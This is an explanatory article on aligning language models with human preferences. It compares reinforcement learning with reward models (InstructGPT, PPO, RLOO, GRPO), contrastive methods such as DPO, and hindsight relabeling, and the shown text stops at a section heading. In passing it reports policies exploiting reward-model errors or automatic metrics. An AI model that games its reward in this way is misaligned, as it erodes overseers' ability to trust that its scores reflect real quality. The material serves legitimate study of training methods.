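# Reinforcement learning, contrastive learning and hindsight instruction relabeling: three ways to align language models with human preferences

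## Learning from human preferences, and the three families of methods

Preference learning trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and a training procedure then changes the model to make similar answers more likely. Developers use it late in building an assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, has learned from written examples to follow instructions. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the technique from agents that learned from human rewards in the 2000s, through the 2017 paper in which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI models whose alignment method was later used for ChatGPT.

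Researchers have found three main ways to turn people's judgements of which answer is better into changes to a language model's parameters. They can fit a scoring model to these judgements and train the language model to score well. They can directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Or they can write the judgement into the instruction and train on both answers. Comparing these methods requires a few concepts, mostly from reinforcement learning and statistics.

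### A model as a policy, and what imitation leaves out

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, written π(y|x) for an answer y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation, and the literature on preferences calls the language model being trained the policy. Because this policy is a probability distribution, sampling it twice on one prompt usually yields two different answers, which an annotator can then compare.

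The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers, typically written by people, and adjusts the parameters to raise the sum of log π(y|x) over the collection. SFT was at first the most common way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, according to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025); RLHF overtook it only once there were instruction datasets with several answers to each prompt, labelled with human preferences. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the same procedure behaviour cloning, and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) suggests that it may not be the best way to use even the demonstrations.

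SFT requires someone to write a good answer, which is harder than recognising one. It also doesn't show the model which answers are bad. Suppose a prompt asks for the safe dose of a painkiller, and the demonstration gives the right figure with a warning. Training raises the probability of that text. An answer with the same wording but the wrong figure may well become more likely too, because the two share nearly all their tokens. More generally, Jiang and colleagues argue that imitating preferred outputs may not stop a model from producing ones people dislike. Preference training changes the unit of supervision, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, so that the target becomes a ranking of candidate answers.

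### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer the annotator preferred. Public datasets get these labels in different ways, and what the literature calls a "human preference" is often a proxy for one. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists HH-RLHF, with 170,000 chats in which an assistant gives two replies and a person marks the better one; a WebGPT dataset of 20,000 comparisons; and SHP, with 385,000 preferences over responses in 18 domains. SHP's labels were inferred from upvotes and downvotes in online communities. UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 instead of people to judge the answers.

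Some projects ask labellers for more than a choice between two answers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several at a time, and a ranking of m answers breaks down into m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs. Each pair still records only which answer was preferred, not how much better it was or why, and dataset compilers typically discard ties. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, measured how much information is lost this way using HelpSteer3, a dataset that combines choices, scores and written comments. The choices alone carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' aggregate preference, and scores and comments added little. That test favours choices because its target was itself a preference. According to the survey, a task such as finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning needs richer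 feedback.

To do statistics on the pairs, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pairs cannot determine an absolute level of quality. Fitting the model means looking for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable. A separate network that supplies those rewards is called a reward model.

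Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that real preferences break the assumption in at least two ways. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Annotators also differ. If half of them like short answers and half like long ones, the formula assigns the short and long answers the same reward, even though no annotator was indifferent.

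### Keeping near the reference model

A policy trained only to earn reward has an extreme optimum. For each prompt it would put all its probability on the single answer with the highest score, and if the score came from an imperfect reward model, that answer might be one that exploits its errors. Most methods therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally the SFT model, and hold the policy near it. This copy is the reference model, π_ref. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

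KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and training moves the policy to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37. If the reference model gave the favoured answer one chance in a thousand and the policy now gives it 90 per cent, the divergence is about 5.9. Promoting an improbable answer therefore increases the divergence much more than reweighting answers that were already plausible. The KL penalty is the divergence times a coefficient β, which the developer sets, and reinforcement learning subtracts this penalty from the reward. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model it started from.

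Gao and colleagues call training answers on-policy when the model being trained generates them at the current step. Answers gathered earlier are off-policy, even if they came from the same model before its first update, and a fixed collection of them is an offline dataset. Offline training is simpler to run because it doesn't require generating new answers or having a judge evaluate them during training. On-policy training requires both, but its feedback addresses the model's current mistakes.

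### The three-way division

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted existing methods into reinforcement learning, contrastive learning and hindsight instruction relabeling, citing seven papers as examples. They made this classification in a review of related work to show where their own method, which alters a model's internal activations, fits in, so it is a working classification without a theory behind it.

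For reinforcement learning, they cite *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the 2022 InstructGPT paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues, and *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2023), by Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues. In this family, preference pairs are used to train a reward model. The policy then generates new answers, and the reward model's scores determine which of them become more likely.

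The contrastive examples, all from 2023, are *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues; *SLiC-HF*, by Yao Zhao and colleagues; and *RRHF*, by Zheng Yuan and colleagues. These methods compute the policy's loss directly from each pair of answers. The loss, which training reduces, falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one. Elsewhere in machine learning, "contrastive learning" usually means training image or text representations.

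Wenhao Liu and colleagues cite *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023), by Tianjun Zhang and colleagues, and *Languages Are Rewards* (2023), better known as Chain of Hindsight, by Hao Liu, Carmelo Sferrazza and Pieter Abbeel, for hindsight relabeling. Hao Liu had no part in the classification. These methods rewrite the instruction once the answer and its quality are known, for instance by adding "good answer" or "bad answer", and then train the model on both preferred and dispreferred answers. When the model is used, the prompt includes the favourable label.

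The judgement thus enters training as a number from another network, as a comparison inside the loss, or as words in the prompt. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as complex, unstable in training and sensitive to hyperparameters (settings that the developer fixes in advance). They say it also takes more computing resources, because it needs a reward model and a value network, which estimates the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. The other two families are lighter and "reward-free", meaning that they train no separate reward model. But Liu and colleagues argue that reward-free methods are more vulnerable to wrong labels and to dull or very short answers that recur in the data, whereas a reward model keeps the policy from training directly on such noise. Citing their own experiments, they add that reward-free methods perform less well than reinforcement learning.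 They regard it as unresolved whether these methods generalise to unfamiliar prompts, but a reward model can score answers to extra prompts that no annotator has labelled.

### Other ways to divide the field

In a 2026 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, Jiang and colleagues sort the methods into four groups by what each maximises. Their RLHF and contrastive groups match those of Liu and colleagues. Hindsight relabeling falls into a broader group, preference-conditioned fine-tuning and generation, which maximises log π(y|x, c), where c is a piece of text that expresses the judgement. This group also includes OpenChat, which marks better and worse training data with different speaker prefixes, and models trained with a numerical score in the prompt. The fourth group is SFT on preferred outputs, which discards the rejected answers and trains the model to imitate the rest.

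Treating SFT as a fourth group makes it clearer what rejected answers contribute. Without rejected answers, the simplest contrastive methods and the conditioned methods both reduce to imitating good answers. The fourth group also shows that a reward model can be used without reinforcement learning. In each round of RAFT, one of the survey's examples, the policy generates several answers to an instruction, a reward model selects the best, and ordinary SFT trains the policy on the selected answers. Such a method has no obvious place among the three families.

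Gao and colleagues object to the usual boundary altogether. Earlier surveys, they say, set reinforcement learning with a reward model against methods based on supervised fine-tuning, among which they count DPO, and the split hides what the two sides share. Following earlier work by Shao and colleagues, they write the update of every method in one form:

gradient = average over (x, y) of (1/|y|) · Σₜ δₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

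Here |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes token yₜ more likely. The coefficient δₜ sets how far to move and whether to move towards the token or away from it. Methods that filter answers and imitate the ones they keep give discarded answers a coefficient of zero. The coefficient depends on the preference label in DPO and on the reward in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues therefore describe a method by its model, data, source of feedback and algorithm. They sort the algorithms by how many answers an update needs (one, a pair or a list), with a separate class for methods that involve no training.

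The choice of data is independent of the choice of loss. DPO usually trains on an offline dataset, but if a judge is available during training, it can also train on fresh answers from the policy. A benefit of on-policy data is therefore not necessarily a benefit of reinforcement learning. Hindsight relabeling fits the common formula less well, because the other methods express the preference through the coefficient. In its plain form, hindsight relabeling gives good and bad answers the same positive coefficient and expresses the preference by changing the prompt x.

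More recent surveys classify the methods differently. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses three categories, but they are supervised learning, which includes DPO, reinforcement learning, and in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt steer the model. Raheja and Pochhi instead compare methods along three axes: the preference model they assume, how they limit drift from the reference model, and whether their data are online or offline. RLHF and DPO both assume the Bradley–Terry model but differ on the other two axes. None of the seven methods in Raheja and Pochhi's comparison table conditions on a feedback label.

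Recent work most often divides methods into those that use a reward model and those that don't. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), *PLOT* (2026) and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* all make this division, and *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* places methods that write the desired scores into the prompt among those without a reward model. Developers can use the division to see whether a method requires training another network. It also groups DPO with hindsight relabeling, although DPO makes a rejected answer less likely relative to the preferred one, while hindsight relabeling trains the model to produce the rejected answer on request.

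## Reinforcement learning against a reward model

InstructGPT is the standard example of the first family. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They fine-tuned it on written demonstrations, trained a reward model on ranked answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the fine-tuned model's scores from the reward model. They did this for models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

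### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI to write and judge answers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Customers had rarely typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3, so the contractors wrote the first batch of prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for 16 passes over about 13,000 training prompts, each with an answer to imitate. The model began overfitting after the first pass, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes kept improving its reward-model scores and human ratings. Since held-out loss was a poor guide to what people would prefer, the team chose its SFT models by reward-model score.

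For the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. To limit costs, only one labeller judged most comparisons. Labellers were told to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a slightly different standard from the one used to judge the results.

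### The reward model's loss

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In place of a probability for every possible next token, it outputs one number for the whole answer. For a prompt with K ranked answers, the loss is the average over all pairs of

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a logarithm and a minus sign, so that a lower loss means that the model found the labellers' choices more probable.

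If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The predicted chance of the labeller's choice is then σ(0.8), or 69 per cent, and the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the predicted chance would be 31 per cent and the loss 1.17. In both cases, training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus the predicted chance, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently hardly changes it.

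The team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs, so the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update solved this and took less computation, because the network had to process each answer only once. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the team could then shift all the scores to make the labellers' demonstrations average zero.

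Policies of every size used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. In a test that split the labellers into five groups, reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of an unseen group 69.6 per cent of the time. The labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would, but still mispredicted more than a quarter of the choices.

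### The objective and PPO

The third step needs prompts but no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts and trained the policy to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

that is, the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. For a single sampled answer, the quantity to maximise is r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The team set β to 0.02. At that value a divergence of 5.9, the cost of promoting a one-in-a-thousand answer to 90 per cent in the earlier example, takes only 0.12 off the reward. The policy can therefore go a long way from the reference model if the reward model scores the result highly. The penalty exists to limit over-optimisation, the exploitation of the reward model's errors.

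The reward model scores only complete answers, but the policy chooses one token at a time, and a good answer may contain some bad choices. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), handles this by training a value network alongside the policy. The value network predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished answer. The advantage of a token, Aₜ, is an estimate of how much better the answer turned out after that token than the value network had predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

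Because sampling is slow, PPO can reuse a batch of answers for several updates. After the first update, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, and repeated updates on old samples can push it much too far. PPO keeps track of the ratio

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

where π_old is not the reference model but the policy as it was when it sampled the batch, a few updates ago at most. For each token it then maximises

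min( ρₜ · Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Schulman's and Ouyang's teams both set ε to 0.2, which makes the limits 0.8 and 1.2. Once training has made a token with an advantage of +1 20 per cent more likely than it was at sampling, the objective stays at 1.2 however much further the probability rises, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens to a token with an advantage of −1 once it is 20 per cent less likely. If an update has accidentally made that token 30 per cent more likely instead, the minimum selects the unclipped −1.3, and the gradient still pushes the token's probability down.

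Schulman and colleagues compared versions of this objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, which was higher than for any variant that instead penalised divergence from the old policy. None of the tests involved language, and researchers later disagreed about whether PPO's precautions suit pretrained language models.

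Running PPO this way means holding four networks in memory:

| Network | What it does | Changes during this step? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No |
| Value network | Predicts the reward from unfinished answers | Yes |

In InstructGPT, the value network began as a copy of the reward model, so the largest run used two networks of 175 billion parameters and two of 6 billion.

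Ouyang and colleagues found that training with PPO alone made the model worse on several public language benchmarks, a loss they call an alignment tax. Raising β a hundredfold didn't reverse the loss, but mixing in updates that raise the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text reversed most of it. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with both kinds of update.

### What the labellers preferred

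The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues present this result by comparing each model's win rate against the same baseline, their 175-billion-parameter SFT model. In direct comparisons between models of equal size, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 ± 3 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour.

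Those comparisons combine the effect of preference training with that of the demonstrations. The comparison with the SFT model comes closer to isolating preference training, and InstructGPT won it about 73 per cent of the time. So ranking answers and optimising against the rankings added a good deal to imitation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a work on the mathematics of these methods, attributes such gains partly to exploration, arguing that the reward model can guide the policy to good answers beyond the demonstrations.

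One weakness of the evaluation was that the people who judged the results had also supplied the training data. OpenAI therefore hired further labellers who had produced none of it, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Prompts written for InstructGPT might also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. However, it was no less biased than GPT-3. Its training labels favoured following the user's instruction, whatever it was, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

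The final run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3's original training, or less than 2 per cent.

### Ramamurthy and colleagues: the algorithm without the preferences

InstructGPT's data were private, so outside researchers couldn't compare other algorithms on them. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, published at ICLR 2023, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) set out to provide public tools and determine whether reinforcement learning was practical for language. Many researchers at the time thought it was too unstable.

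The RL4LMs library connects language models on Hugging Face to several reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO, and can use any function that scores text as the reward. Its companion benchmark, GRUE, has seven tasks: continuing a film review in a positive tone, writing a sentence that uses a given set of concepts, summarising news, describing a table, translating from English to German, answering questions about a story, and making small talk. The models were small even for 2022, with 117 million or 220 million parameters.

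They also proposed an algorithm, natural language policy optimisation (NLPO). A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step, far more actions than most reinforcement-learning algorithms were built to handle. The team suspected that this was a main cause of the instability. NLPO modifies PPO by adding a masking policy, a copy of the policy that is updated only periodically. At each step, the masking policy selects the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p, and NLPO sets the probability of all other tokens to zero when the policy samples. If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and p is 0.9, the first three remain and the fourth is masked. When p is 1, nothing is masked and NLPO is the same as PPO. The masking policy is a further constraint on top of the KL penalty, and unlike the reference model,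 it has already learned something about the task.

On the film reviews, a classifier rated how positive the text was from 0 to 1. Supervised training reached 0.539, PPO 0.602 and NLPO 0.611. Masking gave NLPO only a small advantage there, but when both algorithms followed supervised training, NLPO beat PPO by automatic measures on all seven tasks and by human ratings on all five tasks that people judged.

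In Ramamurthy and colleagues' own summary, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on only two of the seven tasks, so the abstract's broader claim that reinforcement learning is generally better than supervised methods at aligning models to human preferences needs qualifying. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, the order InstructGPT uses, beat supervised training alone on six of seven tasks by automatic measures and on three of five according to human raters. Where automatic measures showed a gain but human ratings did not, the team suspects that the policy had learned to exploit the metric.

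Nearly all the rewards in these experiments were automatic metrics. Some, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. The sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews labeled positive or negative. The paper calls such rewards "automated measures of human preference", but they were not based on people's comparisons of two answers.

The one exception was the task of writing a sentence from given concepts. The team showed crowdworkers 417 pairs of outputs, trained a reward model on the majority choices, and optimised a policy against it. Agreement among the workers was low. New judges preferred this policy's sentences to those of a policy trained on METEOR, a word-matching metric, by 682 cases to 587 (54 per cent). The margin is small, but more than chance would readily explain.

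The paper's algorithm therefore places it in the first family, but its data does not, apart from that one experiment. It provides weaker evidence about learning from preferences than InstructGPT does. It does establish that the reinforcement-learning step needs only a number for each text and works the same way wherever the number comes from. In one of its experiments, a policy trained against a learned sentiment reward outperformed a supervised model that had five times as much data. Labelling a review's sentiment is also easier than writing a review, so this approach may require less human effort.

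### RLOO: answers as each other's baseline

Ramamurthy and colleagues left out REINFORCE, a much simpler algorithm from 1992, because they said PPO had proved strictly superior to it. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that REINFORCE is better than PPO for language models.

REINFORCE treats the whole answer as a single action. It samples an answer, takes its reward R (with the KL penalty already subtracted), subtracts a baseline b, and moves the parameters along

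(R − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The update makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Its variance is a problem because a few lucky or unlucky samples can send it in a poor direction. PPO's value network reduces the variance, but its imperfect predictions bias the update. Ahmadian and colleagues thought this was a poor trade-off for a pretrained model. They reasoned that such a model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its samples vary less than those of a robot controller trained from scratch.

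They tested the argument by varying and removing parts of PPO. The policy reached lower rewards as the advantage estimate gave more weight to the value network's predictions. Clipping took effect less than 5 per cent of the time, and removing it did no harm. This is unsurprising with InstructGPT's settings, because clipping mainly guards against the effects of repeated passes over a batch, and InstructGPT made only one pass.

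Their preferred replacement is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an estimator that Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. The policy samples k answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ

Take four answers with rewards of 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The other three average 0.77 for the first answer, so its advantage is 0.93. The remaining advantages are 0.13, −0.13 and −0.93. Leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. The price is more sampling, but the value network disappears, which leaves three networks in memory. (*Aligning to What?* (2025) counts two fewer networks than PPO needs, but it lists the same three.)

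Ahmadian and colleagues compared the algorithms on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on dialogue from HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are the percentage of outputs that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own answer:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
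| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The ordering is consistent, but the size of the gap in the last column is suspect. PPO's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which looks more like a failed run than a fair test of PPO. The summaries, where PPO trails by 10 points, are probably a better guide. No human judged any of these outputs.

RAFT imitates only the best of the sampled answers, while RLOO also learns from the weaker ones. With two samples, RLOO reached about the same reward as RAFT did with four, or a higher one.

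In one experiment, Ramamurthy and colleagues gave every token equal credit for the final reward, which amounts to treating the answer as one action, and their model's film reviews became markedly less fluent. This result appears to count against REINFORCE. However, the case for REINFORCE assumes a strong starting policy, and they were training a very small GPT-2 with no supervised warm-up, so the result may well be compatible with that case.

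### GRPO: the group-relative advantage

Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed the value network in the same month, for different reasons. Their paper on a mathematical model, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), points out that PPO's value network is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's own average:

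Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

For the four rewards above, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation, taken over the four, is 0.5. The first answer is 0.7 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4:

| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.13 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.93 | −1.4 |

GRPO assigns each answer's advantage to every token in it, then applies PPO's clipped update. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison of answers within the group.

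Without the division, the two columns would differ only by a constant factor, because subtracting the average reward of the other three answers gives 4/3 of what subtracting the average of all four gives. If the four rewards had been ten times closer together, at 1.07, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.93, the RLOO advantages would have shrunk tenfold and the GRPO advantages would have stayed the same. GRPO thus gives a prompt whose answers get nearly equal rewards as much influence as one whose rewards differ widely, which is a drawback when the reward model's small differences are mostly noise.

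Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each and setting β to 0.04. Its accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also improved on Chinese benchmarks that weren't used in this training. The paper doesn't report the same run with PPO, so the figures show that GRPO works, but not how much performance, if any, it loses by dropping the value network.

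### From reward models to answer checkers

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a trained reward model that scored the answers. GRPO is sometimes described as a method without a reward model, as in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. That description fits its later use in mathematics, where a program awards a point if the final answer matches the known solution. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) all train with GRPO or a variant and drop the KL penalty, the first two to encourage exploration. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* takes its reward from a rule-based checker.

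When rewards are either 0 or 1 and one of four answers is correct, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, filters out such groups. It also averages over all the tokens in a group, whereas GRPO averages within each answer first, which gives a token in a long answer less weight. Finally, DAPO sets separate lower and upper limits for the clip. Under the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A higher upper limit gives rare tokens more room to rise, which *AgentMath* describes as important for complex reasoning.

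Researchers were still revising these details in 2026. Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, omits the division by the standard deviation, so its advantages match RLOO's up to a constant factor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the differences among the three variants to that same standard deviation. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing the clip. GRPO remains the usual baseline. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (October 2026) reported a gain of 6 points over it across five mathematical benchmarks, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.6.

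Much of this work no longer learns from preferences. It keeps the sampling and policy update from InstructGPT but uses no human comparisons, reward model or reference model. Dropping the KL penalty is less risky with an answer checker than with a learned score. When Ramamurthy and colleagues removed the penalty from PPO on the film reviews, the sentiment score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but the text became much less natural. Requests for advice or a short story have no answer key, so for these GRPO, like PPO, needs a reward model and some limit on how far the policy can change to raise its score.

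## Direct Preference Optimization

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective as InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning step, expected reward minus a KL penalty, but it uses no separate reward model and samples no answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known formula for the policy that maximises this objective for any given reward. Solving that formula for the reward expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so the loss that normally trains a reward model can train the policy itself.

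### From the objective to the loss

Written as a single average over the policy's own answers to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, without changing which policy is best:

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Now take the reference model, multiply each answer's probability by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

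π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Taking logarithms shows that log π_ref + r/β equals log π\* + log Z(x). With that substitution, the quantity to minimise becomes

KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β).

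Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. The best policy gives them probabilities of 69 and 31 per cent if β is 1, and 99.97 and 0.03 per cent if β is 0.1.

With a real language model, nobody can compute π\* this way, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

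r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), so it cancels. Replacing π\* with the policy in training, and looking for the parameters that make the annotators' choices most probable, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

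This is the loss of InstructGPT's reward model with the score replaced by β · log(π/π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that the implicit reward can represent any preferences that a reward model could. As long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function can be put in this form by adding an amount that is the same for all answers to a given prompt. Adding this amount changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

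### One pair, and the gradient

An answer's log-ratio is log(π/π_ref). Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2 and lowered the dispreferred answer's to −1. The preferred answer is then 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the dispreferred answer is 37 per cent as likely as it was. The margin between their implicit rewards is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The model's predicted probability of the annotator's choice is therefore σ(0.3), or 57 per cent, and the loss is −log 0.57, about 0.55.

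Gradient descent on this loss moves the parameters along

β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the other's. The factor σ(…) weights each pair as in the training of a reward model, by one minus the predicted chance of the annotator's choice:

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, dispreferred | Margin | Loss | Weight |
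|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weighting could cause the model to degenerate, since updates are then no longer scaled down for pairs the model has already learned.

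A small β lets the policy move far from the reference model before the weight shrinks much. In this example, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 29 for the predicted chance to reach 95 per cent.

### The original experiments

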